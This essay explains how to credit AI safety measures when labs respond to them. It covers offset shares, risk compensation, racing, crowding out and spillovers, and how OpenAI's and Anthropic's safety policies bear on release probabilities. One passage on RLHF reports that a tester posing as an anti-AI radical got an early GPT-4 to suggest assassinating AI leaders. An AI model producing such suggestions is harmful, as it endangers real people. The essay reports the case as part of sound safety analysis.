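# Endogenous baselines: how to credit AI safety measures when labs and their rivals respond to them

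## What a no-intervention baseline is and how safety measures change behaviour

AI companies, governments and charitable foundations pay for measures that they hope will make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. A measure can be a filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone build a bioweapon, a better way of training a model to do what its developer wants, or a law that makes companies let outsiders test a model before release. Anyone choosing between measures wants to know how much risk each one removes, which depends on how much risk there would have been without it. The projected path of risk without the measure is the baseline. The phrase "no-intervention baseline" is slightly misleading, because the analyst leaves out only one measure and keeps whatever else companies and governments would have done.

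An AI company decides what to build and when to release it partly based on how dangerous it thinks it is. If a new safeguard makes the company less worried, it may release something it would otherwise have held back, and its competitors may then change their own plans. Most estimates of a safeguard's effect use a fixed baseline, in which the analyst holds everyone's behaviour the same with and without the safeguard. With an endogenous baseline, the analyst lets behaviour change in response to the safeguard (economists call a quantity endogenous when they work it out inside the model).

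### Crediting a measure by subtraction

A risk path is a forecast of danger over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) sets one out for a "takeoff period", the stretch between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the monthly hazards gives the cumulative hazard H, so one percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12. The formula P = 1 − e^(−H) turns that into a probability of about 11%, slightly less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

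Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With three leading companies going at full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance is about 40%, so the regime is credited with a 35-percentage-point reduction. The figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments, which Gan uses for illustration. In his version, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months, when the systems are most capable. Whether or not the analyst sees it this way, such a baseline is mostly a claim about how companies will behave, specifically how far and how fast they will push at the end.

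Forecasters use the same subtraction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% on the assumption that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and fell to 0.4% when safeguards were added. The safeguards were defences at AI companies against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and a legal duty on makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The institute calls the 0.3% the "baseline", but the baseline for judging the safeguards is 1.25%, so together they get credit for a reduction of 0.85 percentage points.

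The forecasters had to take the AI capability as given, so it is the same on both sides of that subtraction. This is a good way to estimate how well safeguards work in a specified situation. But it doesn't show whether AI companies would have released a model that capable without the safeguards, and if they wouldn't have, 1.25% is the wrong number to subtract from.

### The direct effect, the total effect and the offset share

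Some notation helps. Let R(m, a) be the risk of catastrophe, where m is 1 if the measure is in place and 0 if it isn't, and a stands for what the relevant actors do: what labs build, when and how widely they release it, what regulators allow. Call that behaviour a₀ without the measure and a₁ with it. Then:

- direct effect = R(0, a₀) − R(1, a₀)
- total effect = R(0, a₀) − R(1, a₁)
- offset share = 1 − (total effect ÷ direct effect)

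The direct effect is the change in risk if nobody changes behaviour, which is what an analyst gets from a fixed baseline. The total effect is the change after everyone has responded. The offset share is the fraction of the direct effect that the responses cancel.

In an invented example, a lab plans to release a model that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A new safeguard would cut this to 4%, so its direct effect is 6 points. But the lab, now less worried, releases a more capable model instead, which has a 6% risk even with the safeguard. The total effect is therefore 4 points, and the offset share is 1 − 4/6, or one third. An analyst using a fixed baseline would credit the safeguard with 6 points, 50% more than it deserves.

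With the same 10% start and the same direct effect of 6 points, the lab's response could also have led elsewhere:

| Risk after the response | Total effect | Offset share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 points | −0.17 | the response adds to the benefit |
| 4% | 6 points | 0 | no offset |
| 6% | 4 points | 0.33 | partial offset |
| 10% | 0 points | 1 | full offset |
| 12% | −2 points | 1.33 | net rise in risk |

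The definitions do not use R(0, a₁), the risk from the more capable model without the safeguard, but an analyst can easily use it by accident. Suppose the safeguard removes 60% of the risk from either model. The more capable model would then carry a 15% risk without it, and an analyst who compared the released product with its safeguard on and off would credit the safeguard with 9 points, more than double the 4 points it achieved. Engineers can use on/off tests to check whether a safeguard works, but in this example the lab would never have released the product with the safeguard off.

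Traffic researchers reached nearly the same formula first. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans (1991) took the safety change that engineers expect if road users behave as before and multiplied it by (1 + f) to get the change that actually occurs. Here f is a feedback parameter, and the offset share is −f. Evans thought it exceedingly unlikely that f would be exactly zero for any change that road users notice. It would be closest to zero for changes such as protective beams inside car doors, which most drivers don't know about. He cared most about the size and sign of f. He disliked the term "risk compensation", partly because the evidence included responses in both directions and partly because the term implies a mechanism that nobody has yet demonstrated. An advantage of the offset share is that it is only arithmetic, so it is compatible with any explanation of why a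 lab changed its plans.

The offset share depends on whether risk is measured in probabilities or cumulative hazards. If risk falls from 75% to 40%, as in the earlier example, and a response brings it halfway back up, to 57.5%, the offset share is 0.5 in probabilities. In cumulative hazards, the three figures are 1.39, 0.51 and 0.86, and the share is about 0.39. The choice hardly matters for small risks (the example with 10%, 4% and 6% gives 0.33 either way), but for large ones an analyst should state which measure was used.

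The offset share also depends on the date. Trammell (2024) points out in *Notes on risk compensation* that other people usually respond to safety work only after a lag, and until they do, accidents are unambiguously less likely. If the lab in the example needs a year to build its more capable model and releases the original one in the meantime, the offset share is zero for that year. R also covers only risk. The more capable model presumably has some benefits, so an offset of one third doesn't mean that a third of the money spent on the safeguard was wasted.

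### Risk compensation and racing responses

Risk compensation, also called the Peltzman effect, means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. An AI lab can take that extra risk by building a more capable model, or by releasing a model earlier or more widely. If the lab was holding back because of a danger and that danger shrinks, holding back less is sensible from its own point of view.

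Making an AI system safer may still be bad for everyone except its developer. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the dangerous valley problem. A developer won't release a very unsafe system, because even a selfish developer loses from a catastrophe. It will release a very safe one, and mostly no harm follows. Between those extremes, a system can be safe enough for the developer to gain from releasing it, since the developer bears only part of any damage, but still too risky for society. Safety work that moves an unreleased system into this range, and no further, makes things worse. Regulators and the public can also drop their objections to a system that has become somewhat safer.

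Guest and colleagues treat mistakes separately, as a "false sense of security" in which a safeguard looks better than it is and the people deciding on a release relax too much. In the notation, mistakes and knowingly accepted risks both appear as a move from a₀ to a₁. A lab acting on a mistake would regret the move if it knew the facts, so better testing could prevent it, but testing wouldn't stop a lab that understands the risk and accepts it.

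A racing response is a change in a lab's speed or caution that comes from what its rivals do or can do. If a safety technique spreads to every lab, each can use the added safety margin to get ahead of the others, and each knows that the others can do the same. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* names competition as the key difference between AI and everyday cases such as seat belts and bicycle helmets. A measure may also bind only one lab, and its rivals then have to decide whether to take advantage of that. Gan mentions the standard objection from inside the industry that a lab that slows its research may lose commercial leadership. But a rival that no longer feels chased could also slow down, and then the offset share might be negative.

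These responses can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A lab that adopts a new safeguard and then releases a model earlier than planned might be less worried about the model, or it might be worried that a competitor has the same safeguard and will release first.

### Crowding out and capability spillovers

Crowding out happens when outside safety work displaces work the lab would have done itself. Suppose a foundation pays ten researchers to work on defences against jailbreaks, and the lab responds by moving six of its own safety researchers to work unrelated to safety. The net gain is four researchers' worth of safety work, not ten.

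Trammell separates this from risk compensation by varying who moves first. Suppose the lab chooses its own safety work and its level of capability, and outsiders then add more safety work. The lab cannot respond, so the outside work counts in full. If the outsiders move first, the lab can respond by doing less safety work, which is crowding out, by pushing capability further, which is risk compensation, or both. To isolate risk compensation, Trammell then assumes that the lab does no safety work, so it can adjust only capability. He thinks both orders are partly realistic, because people respond to each other all the time, but with delays.

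Companies already have strong commercial reasons to work on alignment (getting an AI system to act as its developer intends) where it makes their products more useful. Guest and colleagues worry that public money for such work may simply replace corporate money. They would prefer public funders to concentrate on work that mainly reduces large-scale risks, because companies are more likely to neglect it.

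The calculations are simplest if m stands for the safety work the world gains after subtracting whatever the lab drops, and a covers only capability, timing and deployment. Otherwise, an analyst will count crowding out as offset. The two also have different limits. Crowding out can't exceed the safety work the lab was already doing, whereas a lab can in principle raise capability until the risk is higher than it was at the start.

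A capability spillover happens when a safety technique itself makes AI more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. As Guest and colleagues note, developers can use RLHF to make models decline harmful requests and also to make them better at summarising text. OpenAI first used RLHF on GPT-4 with the aim of making it as helpful as possible. At that stage, a tester posing as an anti-AI radical got the model to suggest assassinating leaders in the field. OpenAI then did a further round of RLHF aimed at making it harmless. An estimate of RLHF's effect on risk therefore has to specify what the developer trained the model to do.

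RLHF is also Trammell's example of risk compensation, which is probably one reason people confuse risk compensation with spillovers. RLHF makes models more reliable, so labs may become comfortable releasing more capable ones. Trammell adds in a footnote that this is distinct from RLHF having helped labs develop those capabilities in the first place, which is a spillover because it changes what labs can build rather than what they are willing to release.

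Spillovers can happen in several ways. Guest and colleagues point out that a more useful product earns more money, which pays for the next training run, and can also help researchers build its successor. Research into the inner workings of models can suggest better designs. One team that extended the length of text a model can handle said such research had inspired its work. Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental discoveries like this matter much, because so many people are already looking for capability gains on purpose.

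If a technique makes the planned model itself more capable and therefore more dangerous, that spillover belongs in the direct effect, because it happens even if nobody changes any plans. If extra revenue leads the lab to decide on a larger training run, the spillover belongs in a₁. It still deserves its own line in the estimate, separate from relaxed caution, because it could happen at a lab that never considered safety and so had no caution to relax.

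### Where the idea came from

People noticed that drivers use up safety improvements before the effect had a name. Evans opens his chapter with a remark from the late 1930s that better brakes won't by themselves make driving safer, because drivers learn the new stopping distance and leave the same relative margin as before. In 1949 Smeed, who also wrote about road accidents, accepted that drivers would nearly always tend to respond this way, but saw no reason why this should bring accidents back to exactly the old number.

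The Peltzman effect is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 paper *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* objected to a fixed baseline. Existing "technological studies" implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without the safety devices required by law, but they ignored how drivers respond to the devices. Peltzman had his research assistant estimate statistically how many deaths there would have been without the devices. He compared the estimate with actual deaths and concluded that drivers' responses had offset the devices' benefit almost completely. Other researchers later disputed this. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the magnitude. In Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, the economist Randall Kroszner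 credits Peltzman with the first systematic, empirical treatment of unintended consequences. Kroszner places the work at the University of Chicago of the 1970s, where Peltzman's colleague George Stigler had for some years been asking whether regulation achieved anything.

The early formal work on AI was about competition. In August 2022, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe wrote a working paper on the trade-off between safety and performance. That December, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) released *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive version built with Modeling Cooperation that let readers set the parameters. A companion paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), examined when a state would deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. In December 2023, Guest and colleagues described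 the dangerous valley in a paper for funders of alignment research.

Trammell wrote in 2024 that people working on existential risk had given risk compensation relatively little formal, public attention. He modelled one lab with no competitors to show the logic in its simplest form, and said he didn't know whether to expect the effect of risk compensation in AI to be large or small.

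## Deciding what would have happened without the measure

The lab in the earlier example was going to release some model whether or not it had the safeguard. Often a lab could instead keep the model to itself for a while. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a lab releases its new model without a safeguard, 4% if it releases the model with the safeguard, and 1% if it holds the model back (someone might still steal it, or it might cause an accident inside the lab). With the safeguard, the lab will certainly release. Without it, the lab would release with probability q. The baseline, in percentage points, is then

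10q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 9q

The risk with the safeguard is 4%, so the total effect is 9q − 3 points, which is positive only if q is more than one third. If q is lower, adding the safeguard makes a catastrophe more likely, even though it works as its designers intended.

This result follows from two cases. With probability q, the model would have come out anyway, and the safeguard lowers the risk by 6 percentage points. With probability 1 − q, the model comes out only because of the safeguard, and the risk rises from 1% to 4%. The average reduction in percentage points is 6q − 3(1 − q), which is again 9q − 3.

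An analyst who uses a fixed baseline and assumes the model is released credits the safeguard with 6 points, whatever q is. A more careful analyst might use the same q with and without the safeguard and credit it with 6q, since the safeguard does nothing if the model is never released. But 6q can't be negative, so this analyst would also never find that a safeguard had done harm.

| Chance of release without the safeguard (q) | Baseline risk | Credit with q held the same | Total effect |
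|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 2/3 | 7% | 4 points | 3 points |
| 1/2 | 5.5% | 3 points | 1.5 points |
| 1/3 | 4% | 2 points | 0 points |
| 1/10 | 1.9% | 0.6 points | −2.1 points |
| 0 | 1% | 0 points | −3 points |

Two analysts can agree on how well the safeguard works and still disagree about whether it helps. If one puts q at 0.2 and the other at 0.6, their estimates are −1.2 and +2.4 points.

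The one-third threshold depends on the invented numbers. In general, the safeguard lowers risk only if q exceeds (s − h) ÷ (u − h), where u is the risk of an unsafeguarded release, s the risk of a safeguarded one and h the risk if the lab holds back. If a weaker safeguard leaves a 7% risk, q must exceed two thirds, which is an example of the dangerous valley. With the original safeguard, holding back might leave a 3% risk if customers who can't get this model would switch to a rival's less protected one, and the threshold would then drop to one in seven. If h is 4% or more, that safeguard can't raise risk. The lab might also be unsure about releasing even with the safeguard. If it would do so with probability p, the total effect under the original numbers is a risk reduction of 9q − 3p percentage points.

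### What written safety policies reveal about q

Several labs have published policies on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous, but these policies are of limited help in finding q.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For instance, a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat is High. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help is Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models even during development, and promises to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

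If OpenAI follows this policy, q is close to zero for a High model with no safeguards, and in the example the safeguard has a total effect of −3 points. The safeguard seems not worth building because it is compared with a baseline that the policy has already lowered to 1%. A lab with neither the policy nor the safeguard might release the model at a 10% risk, so the policy and the safeguard together are worth 6 points. An analyst therefore has to say whether the measure is the safeguard, the policy, or both.

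A model that loses one safeguard also usually has others. OpenAI's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and limiting access to trusted users. A lab without good monitoring might rely more on refusals or release to fewer customers. If that second-best arrangement leaves a 5% risk and the lab would certainly go ahead with it, monitoring gets credit for reducing the risk by 1 percentage point.

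The baseline also depends on whether the lab will keep to its policy. An internal group at OpenAI advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a lab's policy covers a given model, and a 70% chance that the lab then sticks to it. The lab holds back with probability 0.63, so q is 0.37 and the safeguard lowers risk by about a third of a point. If the 70% becomes 80%, q is 0.28 and the safeguard raises risk by about half a point. Probably no one can estimate a lab's resolve that precisely.

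### Policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework also includes a clause about competitors, which drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A rival's release can therefore raise q, although the release that becomes more likely would have weaker safeguards rather than no safeguards.

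The clause is probably still in force. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December. The deployment rule in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has no exception for rivals, but OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

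Anthropic has gone further in tying its conduct to its competitors'. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause. Taken literally, the old policy put q near zero regardless of what anyone else did.

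Anthropic dropped this in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* highlighted the new condition on delay, which applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

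The July 2026 update, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps that condition. The firm commitments to delay cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
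- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

It may pause in other circumstances too, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but it doesn't promise to.

For a highly capable Anthropic model, q should be low if the company is well ahead or if all its serious competitors are careful, and higher if a careless rival is close behind. Holding back also does the least good when such a rival is close, because the rival's model will probably come out anyway. The higher q and the smaller benefit from holding back both favour the safeguard, so the same safeguard at the same company could deserve credit in a close race and blame when the company is comfortably ahead. For misuse involving known biological and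 chemical weapons, however, q should stay low, because Anthropic plans to maintain its current protections whatever its competitors do.

People disagree about how much version 3.0 changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the new approach, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. If so, q was always higher than the headline commitment implied. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard labs' safety commitments as worthless.

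That last view seems too strong, since labs do sometimes hold models back. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, OpenAI describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the policies are better evidence about what would raise or lower q than about its level.

A rule that bound every lab would make q easier to estimate. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed common standards that would require companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they leave open how anyone would enforce these standards. With effective enforcement, q would be close to zero everywhere, and a lab that held back wouldn't lose customers to a less careful rival. Most of the credit for lower risk would then go to the rule, and a new safeguard would mainly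 determine how soon labs could release their models.

### Baselines that move as rivals release

Labs also use the word "baseline" when they judge a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds relative to some reference point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two such baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that the policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

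OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both use a fixed date as the baseline for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but both can let rivals' latest models affect whether the company accepts the danger. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to decide whether it gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons, but takes account of the risk from other companies' deployments when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and separately allows itself to consider the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway.

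A post-AI baseline rises every time someone releases a more dangerous model. Suppose the risk without modern AI is 1%, each new model adds one percentage point, and every lab will release a model if it adds no more than 1.5 points to the baseline. Against the pre-AI baseline, the first model passes and the second fails, because it would bring the risk to 2 points above the baseline. Against a post-AI baseline, which already includes the first model's risk, the second model adds only one point, so it passes, and so does every model after it. After six releases the risk is 7%, even though every lab has followed its rule. The conference paper warns that each model can look incrementally safe in this way while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high.

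For a single decision, though, there is a good argument for the post-AI baseline, because withholding a dangerous model may prevent very little if a similar one is already freely available. But the lab's own release then becomes part of everyone else's baseline. A lab that says its model adds one point has left out the later releases that its rivals will find easier to justify. Judging a safeguard against a fixed baseline has the same flaw. OpenAI's version counts only other companies' models, so its earlier releases can't directly excuse its next one, but they can do so indirectly if competitors respond to them.

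Anthropic has put some checks on this reasoning. It has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the industry's total risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body) must both approve the report justifying it.

For someone estimating a safeguard's effect, the main consequence is that q changes over time. As rivals release, a lab with a post-AI baseline becomes more willing to release without the safeguard. In the invented example, q might rise from 0.2 in January to 0.5 in December, which would change the safeguard's total effect from −1.2 to 1.5 points even though the safeguard itself stayed the same.

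### Projections that already assume safety work

Labs plan years ahead, and their plans depend partly on safeguards that don't exist yet. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards that Critical models would need, but expected to update the document before it had any such models. It also said it would need to design and deploy safeguards it could rely on for safety and security. More recently, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use and then to customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

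A "no intervention" baseline has to remove both the safeguard and whatever the lab planned because it expected the safeguard. An analyst who projects future capabilities from plans like these and removes only the safety work will get a baseline with very high risk. That baseline assumes labs would still build and release everything they hoped to, even without the protection they expected when they made the plans. This is the earlier mistake of using R(0, a₁) as the baseline.

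This matters even before the safeguard exists. Say a lab starts an expensive training run in January because it expects researchers to finish a monitoring tool by December. There are then two different things to estimate:

| What happens | Risk |
|---|---|
| The lab expects the tool, and it arrives | 4% |
| The lab expects the tool, and it fails to arrive | 6.8% |
| The lab never expects the tool, and trains a weaker model | 3% |

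The 6.8% assumes a 60% chance that the lab releases the model anyway, at a risk of 10%, and a 2% risk if it doesn't, because a more powerful model now exists for someone to steal. In December, finishing the tool is worthwhile because it cuts risk by 2.8 points, to 4%. But the programme as a whole raised risk by 1 point, because its promise led the lab to build the more powerful model. A funder deciding in January whether to start the programme should use the 3% baseline, and a funder deciding in December whether to rescue it should use the 6.8%.

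Anticipation can also lead an analyst to give a safeguard too little credit. An expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe will probably include the effect of whatever safety work the expert thinks is coming. If release is certain, the risk is 4% with the safeguard and 10% without it, and the expert gives the safeguard an 80% chance of arriving, the forecast will be 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10%, or 5.2%. Subtracting 4% from that credits the safeguard with only 1.2 percentage points, when the right answer is 6. The analyst can avoid this by explicitly asking for the risk if the safeguard never arrives and the labs know it won't.

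### Risk per release or total risk

Even with the right counterfactual, the estimate depends on what the analyst counts. As planes became safer, for example, people flew much more, so the risk per flight fell much faster than the number of deaths would suggest. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne add that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger planes and therefore to deadlier crashes, although they accept that mass air travel is worth the occasional crash.

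Similarly, a safeguard might halve the risk from each AI release, from 2% to 1%, but lead a lab to release three models a year instead of one. Annual risk would then rise from 2% to almost 3%, although someone who measured risk per release would report a 50% reduction.

OpenAI mostly assesses risk one deployment at a time. It expects to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments may need few new ones. This makes each extra release cheaper, so safety work is more likely to affect the number of releases. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models together every three to six months, which is closer to a measure of total risk, though still only for one company. For catastrophic risk, it's hard to see a good reason to prefer the per-release figure, because the public is exposed to all the releases.

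### Probability or severity

A measure can also make a catastrophe less likely for now and worse when it comes. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this possibility to argue against much of AI safety work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually. Giving her the chalk turns a few broken bones into a likely death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

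1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They suggest counting an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect things to go worse as a result.

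It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them doesn't lead to more dangerous instruments.

An optimist would reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. Safety measures are carried out by fallible people and institutions. Near-perfect safety requires very precise control, whereas causing damage doesn't. And even if safety and danger stay balanced on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous once systems are powerful enough.

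The third premise matters most for estimating the offset, but it isn't enough for the argument, because minimising the harm from the *first* failure isn't the same as minimising harm overall. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If nobody can save the town or the city, saving the village is still obviously right, even though it makes the first attack larger. They reply that we can't be certain what comes later, since the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

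So a lot depends on whether a small disaster would prevent a large one. Suppose a weak AI system is about to fail and kill 10,000 people, and a more powerful one will later have a 50% chance of killing a million. If the first disaster has no effect on the second, preventing it saves 10,000 lives. But if there is a 20% chance that it would scare people into never building the powerful system, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 + 0.8 × 500,000 = 410,000 without the safety measure and 500,000 with it. On these numbers the argument succeeds even without a very large chance that people would learn from the disaster.

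The safety measure may still be useful later. If it also reduces the powerful system's chance of failure from 50% to below 41%, it saves lives in expectation. The premise of certain failure rules this out, but the reasons for doubting that safety can be perfect don't show that a measure can't reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 40%. Cappelen and colleagues would probably answer that the possible damage has no upper limit, so even a small remaining chance of failure eventually becomes intolerable. That is a stronger reason to worry about building ever more powerful systems than to reject a particular safety measure.

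They also concede that some measures reduce both the chance of a fall and the damage it does. If someone fixes handles to the cliff, the climber will get higher, but she can also grab one on the way down. Monitoring that catches malicious users before they do much harm looks more like a handle than chalk. A training method that makes a model behave well until it is much more powerful could be like chalk.

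An analyst who reports only the chance of a catastrophe before 2030 will give full credit to a measure that postpones one until 2031. Reporting expected deaths over a longer period would avoid this error, but it would require some very uncertain guesses about the 2030s.

### Risk alone or risk against benefits

When a safeguard leads a lab to release a model it would have held back, people get the benefits of the model as well as the risk. Suppose society would accept b extra percentage points of catastrophe risk in exchange for those benefits. In the first example, the safeguard makes a release more likely by 1 − q, so its net value in points of risk is

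9q − 3 + b(1 − q)

When b is zero, q has to be above one third, as before. The threshold falls to one quarter when b is 1 and to one seventh when b is 2. If b is 3 or more, the safeguard never does net harm, because the benefits of an extra release make up for the whole increase from 1% to 4%.

The right b depends on how long the lab would otherwise have held back. A six-month delay loses only six months of the model's benefits, so b may be small even for a very useful system. The 1% risk of holding back needs the same caution, because a lab that waits six months will probably release something afterwards, and that release has its own risk.

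It also matters who chooses b. Anthropic promises to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. When it relies on marginal risk, it will include its ability to contribute to safety research and policy among the benefits it considers. These may be real benefits, but a company that profits from a release isn't a neutral judge of them. Cappelen and colleagues are sceptical of the whole exercise because one can imagine a comparable harm for every large benefit one can imagine from advanced AI. An analyst can avoid some of this dispute by publishing the change in risk and the change in release dates separately, so that readers can apply their own value of b.

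## Modelling how one lab responds when its systems become safer

In the examples so far, the analyst had to supply the lab's response, either as the risk of the model it switches to or as q, its chance of releasing without the safeguard. The analyst can instead derive the response from an assumption about what the lab wants. Trammell does this in *Notes on risk compensation* for a single lab with no competitors. His model is simple enough to solve by hand, and under the assumption about the lab's preferences that he considers more typical, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

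### The lab's choice

People outside the lab first do an amount S of safety work. The lab then chooses C, which represents both how capable to make its AI system and how widely to deploy it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe straight away or turns out to be safe. P is the probability of survival, so the risk R from earlier is 1 − P.

The lab gets a utility of 0 from a catastrophe and C + k from survival, where k is how much the lab prefers life without risky AI to a catastrophe. At C = 0, the lab stops at the most capable system that carries no existential risk, so k includes whatever people get from safe AI. C is measured so that each extra unit gives the lab one more unit of utility, so the payoff can be linear in C even if the lab cares less about each extra dollar of revenue.

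For survival, Trammell uses P = e^(−C/S). Survival is certain at C = 0, becomes less likely as capability rises, and becomes more likely with more safety work. Only the ratio of C to S matters, so doubling both leaves survival unchanged. The lab maximises its expected utility:

EU = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The solution takes a few steps:

1. The derivative with respect to C is e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S].
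2. The bracket is positive when C + k is below S and negative when it is above S, so the lab does best at C + k = S, or C = S − k.
3. If S is less than k, the bracket is negative even at C = 0. The lab then stays at C = 0 and survival is certain.
4. If S is greater than k, putting C = S − k into the survival formula gives P = e^(−(1 − k/S)).

The probability of survival then depends on S and k as follows:

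| Safety work (S) | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 61% |
| 3 | 26% | 37% | 51% |

When k is zero, the lab considers life without risky AI exactly as bad as a catastrophe. The lab's response then fully offsets any safety work, so S drops out of the survival formula. When k is positive, which Trammell thinks is the more typical case, the chance of survival falls as S rises. Safety work improves survival only if k is negative, meaning that the lab considers life without risky AI worse than a catastrophe. Such a lab is still the most dangerous of the three at every level of S.

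The value of k matters so much because it determines how far the lab raises C when S rises. One more unit of C raises the lab's utility by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers survival by a proportion 1/S, and the lab stops adding capability where these are equal. If S goes from 2 to 4, the proportional loss halves, so C + k has to double. With k = 0, C doubles and the ratio of C to S stays the same. With k = 1, C + k goes from 2 to 4, so C goes from 1 to 3. Capability triples while safety work only doubles, so survival drops from 61% to 47%.

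When k = 1 and S rises from 2 to 3, survival would rise from 61% to 72% if the lab stayed at C = 1, a direct effect of 11 points. But the lab moves to C = 2 and survival falls to 51%, so the total effect is −9 points and the offset share is about 1.85. With k = −1, the same rise in S gives an offset share of 0.72. The offset share is undefined when the direct effect is zero. This happens when S rises from 1 to 2 with k = 1, because the lab was doing nothing risky at S = 1. In that case an analyst should report only the total effect, which is −39 points.

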